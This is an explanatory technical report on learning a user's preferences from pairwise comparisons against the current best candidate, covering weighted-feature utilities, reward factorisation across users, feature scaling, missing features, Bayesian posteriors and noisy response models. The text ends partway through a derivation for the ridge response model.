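# Learning a user's preferences by comparing new candidates with the current best

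## The problem and the basic procedure

Preference learning by comparison is a way to find an output that suits a person who cannot say in advance what they want. A system produces a candidate, such as a text, an image or a robot's behaviour, and asks the person whether they prefer it to the best candidate they have seen so far. The person does not have to write a specification or score the candidates. The system uses each answer to infer something about what the person values and to choose the next candidate.

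The method is meant for people who recognise a good result more easily than they can describe one. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007), in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, give the example of a computer graphics artist trying to make a rendered surface look right. The software has parameters such as a "Fresnel reflectance coefficient", which interact in ways the artist cannot foresee, so the artist moves one slider, waits for the image, and then moves another. But the artist can easily tell which of two finished images is closer to the one in mind. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, describe a similar difficulty with robot swarms. The expert knows how the swarm as a whole should behave but can neither write a formula that rewards each robot for doing its part nor demonstrate the behaviour. The expert can, however, watch two attempts and rank them.

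A score out of ten can carry more information than a yes or no, but people do not use scales consistently. Brochu and colleagues point out that a person's use of a scale can drift over a session, so that a seven at the start and a seven at the end mean different things. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar problems with ratings, as well as problems with comparisons. A yes or no carries at most one bit, so the system has to ask more questions. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single set of scores can reproduce. They may also change their aim partway through.

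Users may not have a fixed preference to find. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, acknowledge evidence from behavioural economics that people construct some of their preferences while choosing. They still assume an underlying utility as a "methodological convenience", arguing that a recommender needs some way to find out what people prefer, whether they held the preference beforehand or formed it while choosing. The rest of the method depends on the same assumption.

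### Utility, features and weights

The *utility* of a candidate is a number for how much the user values it. Nobody observes this number, and the system has to infer it from the user's answers. The *features* of a candidate are its measured properties, such as the length of a text or the time a robot spends in each part of a room. The *weights* state how much each feature counts for this particular user, and utility is the weighted sum of the features:

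U(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + wₙφₙ(y)

Here y is the candidate, φ₁(y) to φₙ(y) are its features, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The system can compute the features of any candidate it has produced, so it only has to learn the weights.

The *current best* is the candidate that has won the user's comparisons so far, and the *challenger* is the new candidate compared with it. A handful of answers can't determine the weights exactly, so the system keeps a probability distribution over them. This distribution is called the *prior* before the first answer and the *posterior* once it takes into account the answers so far.

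Suppose someone wants a thank-you note, and the system scores each draft from 0 to 10 on brevity and warmth. The user has compared drafts A and B and chosen A, but has not seen a third draft, C. The system does not have access to the user's true weights, which are 0.5 for brevity and 0.6 for warmth. After one answer, it estimates them as 0.7 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth.

| Draft | Brevity | Warmth | True utility | Estimated utility |
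|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

Draft A is the current best. The system estimates that C is better, so C is a sensible challenger. If the system shows C, this user will reject it unless they make a mistake. C scores two points higher than A on brevity but two points lower on warmth, so the rejection implies that the user cares more about warmth than brevity, the opposite of what the system had estimated.

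### The loop

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) presents the procedure as a short algorithm, restated below in this report's terms.

1. Start from a prior over the weights and a first candidate, which becomes the current best.
2. Use the posterior (in the first round, the prior) to choose a challenger, and show it to the user.
3. Ask whether the challenger beats the current best.
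4. Record the pair and the answer. If the current best lost, put the challenger in its place.
5. Update the posterior with the new answer.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the user wants to stop.

Steps 2 and 5 involve most of the technical work. The update has to allow for mistaken answers, and the choice of challenger has to balance how much the user will probably like the candidate against how much the system will learn from the comparison.

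In the 2014 version, the user looks at one new candidate per round and compares it with their memory of the current best. Akrour and colleagues chose this over showing two new candidates each round because it demands less of the user. They expected it to reduce performance only slightly, but left bounding the loss to later work. The choice matters less for short texts and images, because a system can show the two candidates side by side.

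Choosing between candidates is hardest for the user at the beginning and end of a run. Early on, the candidates may be so far from what the user wants that they all look equally irrelevant. Near the end, the candidates are all good and differ little, which is when people are most likely to pick the wrong one. Akrour and colleagues warn that a discouraged user answers less consistently, which leads to worse candidates and further discouragement. Their model of the user's answers therefore allows for errors.

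### How accurate the utility has to be

The aim is to find a good output, and learning the user's tastes accurately is useful only as far as it helps do that. In the example, if the user prefers A to B, the weight on brevity must be more than 0.6 times the weight on warmth. If the user also rejected C, the weight on brevity would have to be less than the weight on warmth. Draft A is the best of the three for all positive weights between those limits, so further questions could narrow the range but could not change which draft the user should get.

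Brochu and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing optimisation from regression. Regression aims to fit the utility equally well everywhere, while optimisation only needs a good fit near the maximum, so badly misjudging how much the user dislikes two poor candidates does no harm. A system that tries to fit the utility well everywhere will ask the user about many candidates unrelated to what they are looking for.

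Comparing new candidates with the current best saves the most effort when the user needs only a single output. Many language model applications reuse the preference weights for later requests, where the candidates will have other combinations of features. A distinction that made no difference among three thank-you notes may then decide which answer the user gets. The weights therefore need to be accurate over a wider range of candidates, and a system that has only explored candidates similar to one good output may not have learned enough.

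### One user or many

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known use of comparisons in AI, works differently. Developers collect comparisons from many people and use them to train a reward model, a function that scores any response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) explain that standard RLHF treats everyone as having the same tastes, because developers fit one reward function to make the whole collection of comparisons as probable as possible.

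When people disagree, a shared reward model averages their preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal response to a casual one and another prefers the casual one. The model scores the two responses about equally, which helps neither user.

The value of learning each user's preferences depends on how much people's tastes differ. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated this using votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. If each user had to settle on one of ten models, the best choice for 53% of their simulated users would differ from the best choice for the average user. However, this estimate treats each difference in taste as a lasting trait.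 Fradkin and colleagues did not use repeated votes by the same visitor, so they cannot separate such traits from changes in one visitor's taste between votes.

With a pooled model, a new user doesn't have to answer any questions, and where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as a correct answer, other people's comparisons are good evidence about what this user wants. The two approaches also combine well. Shenfeld and colleagues learn a set of features from many people's comparisons, and then need only a few answers from a new user to estimate that user's weights on those features. Fradkin and colleagues use the distribution of tastes in the population as the prior for each individual.

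### Two senses of "best"

Descriptions of these methods often use "the best so far" for the option that a new candidate is compared with. The phrase can mean either the current best, which the user's answers determine, or the option with the highest estimated utility, here called the model's favourite. In the table, the current best is A and the model's favourite is C.

The current best and the model's favourite can differ because the user has not seen the favourite yet, as in the example, or because the user has made a mistake. If the current best is a good candidate but loses a comparison by mistake, the loop replaces it immediately, whereas the posterior uses every answer and may still give that candidate the highest estimate. The model's favourite is therefore more robust to noisy answers, but it is also more vulnerable to errors in the model. If the features leave out something the user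 cares about, an unseen candidate can have a high estimated utility and still disappoint the user, while the current best has at least won a direct comparison.

Published methods differ in which one they use, and some use both. In *Programming by Feedback*, the user always judges the challenger against the current best, but when the user stops, the system generates its final output from the posterior. Viappiani and Boutilier recommend the option with the highest expected utility. The "current best" of Brochu and colleagues is the highest estimated value so far, so it is a model's favourite in the terms used here. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, always show the model's favourite from a fixed pool of responses. They pair it with the response that could beat it by the widest margin under some set of weights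 that the user's answers have not yet ruled out.

### Where the method comes from

Akrour and colleagues trace this kind of interactive search to 2007 work on image rendering by Brochu and colleagues, who modelled utility as a Gaussian process (a flexible probability distribution over functions) defined directly on the renderer's parameters, rather than as a weighted sum. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, applied comparisons to search engines. Their algorithm keeps a current ranking function, tries a slightly altered version, and moves towards the altered version if it wins. It picks the winner from many users' clicks, so it tunes one ranking for a population, and it keeps no posterior. The combination of weighted sum and posterior comes from Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), whose *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation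 Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* deals with systems that recommend products. They proved that, under general assumptions, the best set of products to recommend is also the most informative set to ask about. Akrour and colleagues applied these ideas to robots in their 2012 and 2014 papers. Their system searches among control programs, but the user judges only the resulting behaviour, which can change a great deal after a small change to the program.

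Work from 2025 and 2026 applies the same ideas to generative models. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) continues the line of work from 2007, using images from such models. For language models, the weighted sum has become common, but comparing each new candidate with the current best has not. Shenfeld and colleagues choose both responses in each pair to reduce uncertainty about the weights. In each round of their simulations, Fradkin and colleagues compare a response from the model they estimate to be best for the user with one from another model chosen at random. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, compute a posterior from a fixed batch of comparisons and use the average weights to blend several specialised models into one for that user. These studies are good evidence on whether a few comparisons can reveal a person's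 weights, but weaker evidence on the loop itself, because none of them keeps the winner of one comparison for the next.

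## Writing utility as a weighted sum of features

Papers on preference learning usually write the weighted sum in a shorter form:

U(y) = ⟨w, φ(y)⟩

Here φ(y) is the list of candidate y's feature values, and w is the list of the user's weights. The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of each feature value times its weight. When candidates are responses to a request x, such as a prompt to a language model, the features can also depend on x. In that case φ(y) becomes φ(x, y), and the weights stay the same.

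A comparison depends only on the *margin*, which is the utility of the challenger y minus that of the current best y*:

margin = ⟨w, φ(y) − φ(y*)⟩

Any feature on which the two candidates are equal cancels out, so comparing two equally warm thank-you notes gives no information about the weight on warmth. More generally, Shen and colleagues state that answers give no direct information about directions at right angles to every feature difference the user has judged. Even after the user has compared a hundred pairs of notes that differ only in brevity, the estimate of the weight on warmth still depends entirely on the prior.

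### Describing the output, not the settings

A system produces each candidate from settings, such as the sliders of an image renderer or the connection strengths of a neural network that steers a robot. Using these settings as features would let the system go straight from the weights to the best settings. Akrour and colleagues argued in 2012 against doing this for robots, after earlier experiments had failed to learn an expert's preferences from a controller's parameters. The expert judges only the robot's behaviour, and a small change in the parameters can alter that behaviour arbitrarily. For example, a slightly stronger tendency to turn right at obstacles may take the robot to a completely different place. A weighted sum of the parameters can't represent such jumps, because a small change in the parameters changes the sum only a little.

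The drawback of describing the output is that the system can't easily work backwards from a desired behaviour to the controller parameters that would produce it. It can run a controller and measure what the robot does, so in practice it has to generate many candidates, compute their features and choose among them.

### Where the features come from

The simplest features are measured properties. Akrour and colleagues group the readings from a robot's sensors and motors into clusters of similar readings. Each cluster is a feature, and its value is the share of time the robot spends in it. If the clusters corresponded to moving freely, following a wall and being stuck, a run might have the features (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Nobody has to decide beforehand which situations matter. When the robot discovers a new cluster, earlier runs get the value 0 for it, which is correct because the robot spent no time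 there. Since the shares add up to one, raising every weight by the same amount raises the utility of every run equally, so comparisons can only reveal differences between the weights.

For text, a metric or a language model can score named properties. Pădurean and colleagues had GPT-4o rate meal suggestions on two scales from −1 to 1, one for spiciness and one from animal to plant protein. Shen and colleagues used 16 to 29 standard evaluation measures, depending on the task. Weights on named properties are easy to read, but somebody has to choose the properties in advance.

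Embeddings avoid that choice. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from a text or image, and similar items get similar lists. Pădurean and colleagues used 64 numbers for a text and 512 for an image. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, and there are many more weights than answers. Ten comparisons can constrain at most ten directions in a 64-dimensional space of weights, so the other directions depend on the prior or on limits on the weights.

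A few features may be enough to model a person's preferences. Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, surveyed 30 people about cars, houses and basketball players, using datasets with 33 to 104 attributes. More than 80% of participants said they considered at most five. This supports giving most named attributes a weight of zero, though the attributes people say they considered may not be the ones that drove their choices. It doesn't support setting most of an embedding's weights to zero, because one property, such as warmth, may be spread over many of the embedding's numbers.

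### Learning the features from many users

Another option is to learn a small set of features from other people's comparisons. If people mostly disagree about a few things, such as how formal a response should be, a few features can capture most of the disagreement. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out that people only have to rank pairs of responses, without having to name what they disagree about.

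Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization). Its features are *base reward functions*, each of which scores any response to a prompt. The method has six steps.

1. **Collect the answers in a table.** Each row is a user and each column is a pair of responses. A cell contains 1 if the user prefers the first response and 0 if they prefer the second. Most cells are usually empty.
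2. **Assume that the table has a simple structure.** The probability that user i prefers the first response in pair m is σ(⟨λᵢ, φₘ⟩), where λᵢ is the user's list of J weights and φₘ is the difference between the two responses' features. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a margin into a probability. For the whole table, P = σ(ΛᵀΦ), where Λ holds every user's weights and Φ every pair's feature differences. If the probabilities P were known, undoing σ would leave a large table that factorises into these two much smaller ones.
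3. **Make a first guess with a singular value decomposition.** The real table contains ones and zeros, which serve as a rough stand-in for the probabilities. The decomposition breaks the table into patterns of answers, ordered by how much of the table each one accounts for. Keeping the J strongest patterns gives starting values for Λ and Φ.
4. **Train a neural network to reproduce Φ.** The first guess only covers pairs in the table, whereas the network can compute features for new prompts and responses.
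5. **Refine the network and the weights together.** Training adjusts both to make the observed answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on the squared size of the users' weights.
6. **Estimate a new user's weights alone.** The network stays fixed, and the system fits only J numbers to the new user's answers, again with a penalty on large weights.

Step 5 multiplies unknown weights by unknown features, so the fit has many local optima and the result depends on where it starts. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead of the decomposition, results varied much more between training runs. The penalty stops the features or the weights from becoming very large, which could otherwise happen because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged. Step 6 is easier because the features are fixed, which makes it an ordinary logistic regression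 with a single optimum.

More features can describe a user's tastes more precisely, but each one adds a weight to estimate. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features.

Even with the penalty, the individual features are not unique. Instead of separate features for formality and length, the network could learn their sum and difference, and adjusting each user's weights would give the same utilities. To interpret what the network had learned, Shenfeld and colleagues therefore found the main directions in which the features varied and asked GPT-4 to label them. One label, "Informal vs. Formal", resembled an attribute they had used to create their simulated users.

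The factorisation also needs several users to judge the same pairs, and most datasets don't have this overlap. PRISM, a collection of people's judgments of language model responses, has none. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate 50 users' judgments of each pair, so the features they learned from PRISM reflect disagreements between simulated users. They tested PReF on real people too, but still used features learned from simulated users.

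Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested a similar factorisation on real people's judgments in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, then measured how much the deviations improved predictions on PRISM and a second collection, Community Alignment. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same split for images and penalises the deviation, so that the weights of users who have given few answers stay close to the average.

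The researchers found no reliable improvement from adding personal deviations to the shared weights. On Community Alignment, the shared weights predicted unseen answers about 3 percentage points better than the reward model they started from, but removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For new users, fitting a deviation to five answers made predictions about 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone, and even fitting it to 50 answers did not improve on the shared weights.

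The method can detect personal tastes when they are strong. On invented users with conflicting tastes, a user's own weights predicted 91% of answers, while a single set for everyone predicted 52%. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that real tastes may be weaker or encoded differently. Their features came from one existing reward model, which may retain little of what divides people, and nobody had chosen the pairs to reveal a particular user's taste. The result is therefore a serious warning about personalising from existing data, but weaker evidence about a system that chooses its own questions.

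Eldagla and colleagues also cast doubt on an earlier result. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had reported better predictions from a factorisation much like PReF's. They found that its released code formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen responses as ordinary text, so the punctuation revealed which response had won. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model without personal weights.

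### Fixing the scale of the weights

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which candidate the user prefers. Weights of 0.5 and 0.6 rank every pair of notes in the same order as weights of 5 and 6. The larger weights produce larger margins, so they predict more consistent answers. But many response models divide the margin by a *temperature*, which represents how noisy the user's answers are. Doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves every prediction unchanged, so no number of answers can determine both. The system therefore needs a convention for the size of the weights.

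One convention puts the weights on the unit sphere, meaning that their squares add up to one. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) uses this convention. The weights can be positive or negative, and a separate parameter describes the noise.

A second convention, used by Shen and colleagues, Bose and colleagues, and Liao and colleagues, restricts the weights to the simplex, where none is negative and they add up to one. The weights can then be read as shares of importance, but they cannot show that a user dislikes a feature. Liao and colleagues reverse attributes such as price so that a higher score is always better. This works when everyone agrees on which direction is better, but people disagree about whether a text should be long or formal. In Eldagla and colleagues' test with invented users, a model with one feature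 and no negative weights predicted 51% of answers, about the same as guessing, while one that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. Adding a second feature to the model without negative weights closed the gap, because the new feature could act as the opposite of the original one.

The third convention only limits the size of the weights. Pădurean and colleagues allow any weight vector with a length of up to 3, and scale the features so that the difference between two candidates' feature vectors has a length of at most 1. The margin therefore cannot exceed 3, and under the logistic response model, even the clearest preference produces the expected answer only about 95% of the time.

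The scales of the features also matter, because a weight is the utility per unit of its feature. If the system scored brevity from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, a weight of 0.5 would become 0.05 for the same preferences, and anyone comparing the raw weights would conclude that the user hardly cared about brevity. Scale affects learning too. If the prior treats all weights alike, a feature with ten times the range has ten times as much influence on the margins the system expects.

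Shen and colleagues therefore standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Liao and colleagues rescale each attribute so that the worst value in the dataset is 0 and the best is 1. With this scaling, a weight measures the value of going from worst to best in that dataset, so adding one extremely expensive house would change a buyer's weight on price even if their tastes stayed the same.

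Shen and colleagues also divide the feature differences in each pair by the largest of them. This keeps the margins in a fixed range but discards how far apart the candidates are. Two pairs whose feature differences have the same proportions get the same predicted probability, even if the candidates in one pair are nearly identical and those in the other are easy to tell apart.

### Preferences that no weighted sum can represent

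Suppose a user wants a text of about 200 words and prefers it equally to texts of 100 and 300 words. If length is the only feature, no weight makes the 200-word text best, because a positive weight makes the longest text best, a negative weight makes the shortest best, and a weight of zero makes all three equal.

Adding the square of the length solves the problem. With length ℓ in hundreds of words, a weight of 4 on ℓ and −1 on ℓ² gives:

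| Length in words | ℓ | ℓ² | Utility, 4ℓ − ℓ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 200 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 300 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The utility is still a weighted sum, but it now has a peak. The ratio of the two weights determines where the peak is, so the system can learn a different ideal length for each user. A feature for the distance from 200 words would also work here, but it would give every user the same ideal length.

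Some models that look quite different can also be written as weighted sums. Bose and colleagues describe PAL, an earlier method that gives each user an ideal point z in an embedding space and scores a response by its squared distance from that point. If e is the response's embedding, then −‖e − z‖² = 2⟨z, e⟩ − ‖e‖² − ‖z‖². The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison. For a fixed embedding, the ideal-point model is therefore a weighted sum with one extra feature, ‖e‖². PAL also learns the embedding space, so its features are not fixed.

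Other preferences depend on combinations of features. A user might like jokes in a casual message but not in a formal one, which requires a feature for humour multiplied by formality. Adding every such product in advance soon becomes impractical, because 50 features have 1,225 pairwise products, each with a weight to learn. Some methods replace the weighted sum with a more flexible utility function.

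If the system lacks the right feature, it can draw a wrong conclusion without any sign of error. Suppose length is the only feature and the user prefers 200 words to both 100 and 300. The first comparison favours a positive weight and the second an equally large negative one, so the best fit is zero. The system would conclude that the user doesn't care about length and answers at random.

### When a feature is missing

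The system could compute the square of the length from a measurement it already had, but a property it does not measure is a harder problem. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that the features limit what a system can learn, whether the utility is a weighted sum or a neural network. If two drafts have identical features, any function of those features gives them the same utility.

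Haug and colleagues worked out how much error unmeasured features can cause. They studied robots that learn from demonstrations, but the calculation applies whenever utility is a weighted sum. Suppose the user's weights are 0.6 on warmth and 0.8 on humour, and the system measures only warmth. Two equally warm drafts that are five points apart on humour differ in true utility by 4, but the system cannot distinguish them. In general, the true utilities of two candidates that look the same to the system differ by at most the length of the hidden part of the weights, here 0.8, times the distance between the candidates' full feature lists. Haug and colleagues call this length the *teaching risk*.

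They also proved that if the teaching risk is above zero, the best option is not optimal under any weights on the visible features. The proof assumes that the available options form a continuous region with a smooth boundary. With a short list of drafts, the best draft may still rank first under some weights on those features.

A missing feature can also distort the weights on the others. If the short drafts are usually blunt and the system does not measure bluntness, a user who dislikes bluntness will appear to dislike brevity. That estimate works well until the system produces a short, friendly draft, which it will score too low. Even with the right features, a weight near zero can be misleading. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that demonstrations alone cannot show whether a person considers a feature unimportant or was not paying attention to it, and proposes asking for more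 demonstrations that address the feature.

Some systems try to learn the missing feature. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) learns additional features from the comparisons themselves. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot detects that its features cannot explain a person's corrections and asks the person to teach it the missing one, such as the distance from a laptop.

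*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) adds new features by asking the user to describe them in words. In each round, the system shows its highest-scoring candidate and the user returns a slightly better version, which is more informative than a yes or no. The system then checks whether any set of weights could reproduce all the rankings so far. If none can, it asks why the user's version is better. The reason, such as "I prefer indoor activities during winter", becomes a new feature with an initial weight of zero. In the medium-length text example, the two answers about length would trigger this question.

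Teso and colleagues proved a limit on the average regret, the utility lost by showing a candidate other than the best available. After T rounds it is at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) · Σ(ξₜ + ηₜ)

Here w* is the list of true weights, R is the maximum length of a feature list, and α measures how much of the possible improvement the user's corrections achieve. For each round t, ξₜ accounts for mistakes in the user's correction, and ηₜ is the part of the improvement that comes from missing features. The first term shrinks over the rounds. The second may not shrink if missing features keep contributing to the improvement, so the user's explanations have to supply those features.

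In a test with 20 simulated users and 50 relevant features, the method started with two features and reached a median loss of zero after 41 rounds, by which time it had acquired about 30. A system that had all 50 from the start needed 11 rounds. Systems with a fixed random selection of 20% to 80% of the features never reached zero. On a harder trip-planning task, the method performed about as well from round 50 onwards as a system that had started with 60% of the features, even though it had acquired only about 20 features and the other system had 75.

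These simulated users had exact weights and could always name a feature that contributed to the improvement, though not always the most important one. A real person may not know why one draft is better. Teso and colleagues also assumed that some interface would turn users' explanations into measurable features. A language model could now do much of that conversion by scoring candidates on a criterion the user describes, as GPT-4o did when it scored meals for spiciness.

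The check for contradictions can fail in two ways. If a user makes a mistake, there may be no set of weights that reproduces the rankings even though no feature is missing, and the system will then ask for an unnecessary explanation. The check can also fail to detect a missing feature when the system uses many features. For example, after ten questions with a 64-number embedding, some set of weights will almost always fit the user's answers, whatever they are.

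## From an answer to a posterior over the weights

If the user makes no mistakes, each answer reveals the sign of the margin. When the challenger y beats the current best y*, the user's weights w satisfy

⟨w, φ(y) − φ(y*)⟩ > 0

When the challenger loses, the inequality is reversed. With two features, the weight vectors that make the margin zero lie on a line through the origin, perpendicular to the difference between the candidates' features. The challenger would win under any weights on one side of the line and lose under any on the other, so the answer rules out one side. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. The boundary always passes through the origin, so if the prior treats all directions alike, the first answer rules out exactly half of the prior probability. Later answers can rule out more or less than half of what is left.

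### How the cuts add up

The thank-you notes give a two-feature example. With positive weights, only their ratio matters, so let r be the weight on brevity divided by the weight on warmth. The true weights are 0.5 and 0.6, which makes r about 0.83. Suppose draft A is the first candidate, and the system then shows four challengers:

| Challenger | Brevity | Warmth | Current best | Result | Implication | Range left for r |
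|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 5 | A | loses | r > 0.6 | above 0.6 |
| C | 10 | 0 | A | loses | r < 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| D | 5 | 5 | A | wins | r < 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| E | 10 | 1 | D | wins | r > 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |

Any comparison can narrow the range of possible weights, but only a win also replaces the current best. Draft C lost, so it narrowed the range but left A in place. Draft D beats A whenever warmth counts for more than brevity. The user had already shown this preference by rejecting C, so D was certain to win, and choosing it improved the note without narrowing the range. Draft E both improved the note and narrowed the range.

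The user never has to compare E with A, B or C. E beat D, D beat A, and A beat B and C, so E has a higher utility than every earlier draft under any weights still in the range. If the user makes no mistakes, the current best is therefore always the best candidate shown so far.

With more features, the remaining weights form a region with one flat face for each answer that still limits it. Akrour and colleagues (2012) call this region the *version space*. Each challenger divides it into the weights under which the challenger would win and those under which it would lose, and the user's answer determines which part remains.

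### Directions the answers never reach

Comparisons between notes that differ only in brevity reveal nothing directly about the weight on warmth. In general, the weights can be written as w = u + v, where u is a linear combination of the feature differences the user has judged and v is at right angles to all of them. The inner product of v with each of these differences is zero, so the margin in every comparison depends only on u. Changing v therefore changes no prediction about the answers the user has given, and those answers can't rule out any value of v.

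Shen and colleagues proved a version of this for weights that add up to one. Given u, the distribution of v is the same as in the prior, but the overall distribution of v can still change if the prior links v to u. Suppose the prior reflects that people who value warmth usually value humour too. A user who keeps choosing warm notes will then raise the estimated weight on humour, even if every note was equally funny, because the system infers the user's taste in humour from other people's tastes.

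### When a hard cut goes wrong

Suppose the user picks C over A by mistake. The system then restricts r to values above 1, which permanently rules out the true value of 0.83. If the user next correctly prefers D to A, that answer requires r to be below 1, so no weights fit both answers. The system can detect the contradiction but can't identify which answer caused it.

When features far outnumber answers, the answers usually don't contradict each other. Akrour and colleagues relied on this in 2012, although they expected an expert's rankings to contain errors. The procedure can continue despite such errors, but the region it keeps may not contain the true weights.

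One remedy is to move the boundary. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an answer can be wrong only if the two options differ in utility by at most δ. A win then implies only that the margin is at least −δ. Users can also answer that two options are about equal, which keeps only the weights that give a margin between −δ and δ. The true weights are kept as long as no mistake involves a margin larger than δ. A larger δ protects against larger mistakes, but each answer then rules out fewer weights.

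Some methods keep a region of possible weights and guard against the worst case within it. Viappiani and Boutilier consider the main limitation of these methods to be that they can't deal naturally with noisy answers. The alternative is to make weights less probable when they fit an answer badly, without ruling them out.

### Bayes' rule

Let a₁ to aₜ be the answers so far. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ p(w) × P(a₁ | w) × P(a₂ | w) × … × P(aₜ | w)

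The posterior probability of a set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of each of the user's answers under those weights. Dividing by the total over all weights makes the probabilities add up to one. If the user never errs, each answer has probability 1 or 0, and the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space.

The system chooses each question based on earlier answers. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) requires this choice to depend only on previous questions and answers, plus any randomness unrelated to the user's preferences. Given that history, the system is equally likely to ask the question whatever the true weights are, so the choice of question cancels out of Bayes' rule and does not bias the result. The same holds for a decision to stop. The accuracy of the resulting probabilities still depends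 on the prior and the assumed noise.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that, given the weights, errors in different answers are independent. This assumption is less plausible when every challenger is compared with the current best. If the user misreads the current best and overrates it, that error affects every comparison until that candidate loses. Five rejections may then reflect one error, but the formula treats them as five separate pieces of evidence.

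### Response models

The *response model* supplies the factors P(a | w). Write z for the margin under weights w. These are the common choices:

| Response model | Probability that the challenger wins | Noise setting |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 if z > 0, 0 if z < 0 | none |
| Constant error | 1 − β if z > 0, β if z < 0 | β, the chance of a mistake |
| Gaussian (probit) | Φ(z/s) | s, the standard deviation of the noise |
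| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)) | T, the temperature |
| Ridge | 0 below −δ, 1 above δ, (δ + z)/2δ in between | δ, the width of the zone where mistakes happen |

In the constant-error model, the user is equally likely to make a mistake on every question. That suits slips such as pressing the wrong button, but people are more likely to confuse two nearly equal notes than a good one and a terrible one. In the other three noisy models, mistakes become less likely as the margin grows.

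The Gaussian model assumes that the user perceives each candidate's utility with random error. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) assumes a new error each time an option appears in a comparison. If the error on each candidate has standard deviation σ, the difference between two errors has variance 2σ², so its standard deviation is s = σ√2. The challenger wins if its perceived utility is higher, which happens with probability Φ(z/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

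This form makes predictions easy to compute when the system's uncertainty about the margin is also Gaussian. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives the predicted probability of a win as Φ(μ/√(v + 2σ²)), where μ and v are the mean and variance of the margin. Uncertainty about the user's taste (v) and noise in the user's answers (2σ²) both pull the prediction towards one half.

The logistic model has a similar S-shaped curve. Viappiani and Boutilier note that the user makes a mistake about 27% of the time when the margin equals the temperature, and less than 1% of the time when the margin is five times the temperature. The temperature therefore has to match the size of the margins. Shen and colleagues scale their margins to lie between −1 and 1, so a fixed temperature of 1 would keep every predicted probability between 0.27 and 0.73, however consistent the user was. They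 give the temperature its own prior and infer it along with the weights.

Other researchers estimate more of the noise model from the answers. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimates the size of the errors together with the utility function. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tests a learner that does not know the shape of the error distribution either, and fits a mixture of three Gaussians to answers with logistic errors. This protects against assuming the wrong error distribution, but the system has to learn the extra parameters from the same few answers.

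A comparison may be hard even when the margin is large. For example, someone may find it harder to choose between a short joke and a long formal letter than between two letters. The standard models tend to predict clear answers for such different candidates, because candidates that are far apart in feature space tend to have large margins. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) lists alternatives to a constant noise setting. One makes the answer depend on the direction of the feature difference but not its length. Another shrinks the effect of the margin exponentially as the distance between the candidates grows, so answers about very different candidates become close to guesses.

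### The ridge model in closed form

Akrour and colleagues use the ridge model in their 2014 system. In this model, the user always answers correctly when the margin is larger than δ in either direction. As the margin goes from −δ to δ, the probability of a win rises linearly from 0 to 1.

The system does not know δ, so they assume that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and an upper limit M, and average over it. Take a positive margin z smaller than M. If δ is below z, the margin lies outside the zone of mistakes and the challenger wins for certain. If δ is above z, it wins with probability (δ + z)/2δ, which equals 1/2 + z/2δ. The average is

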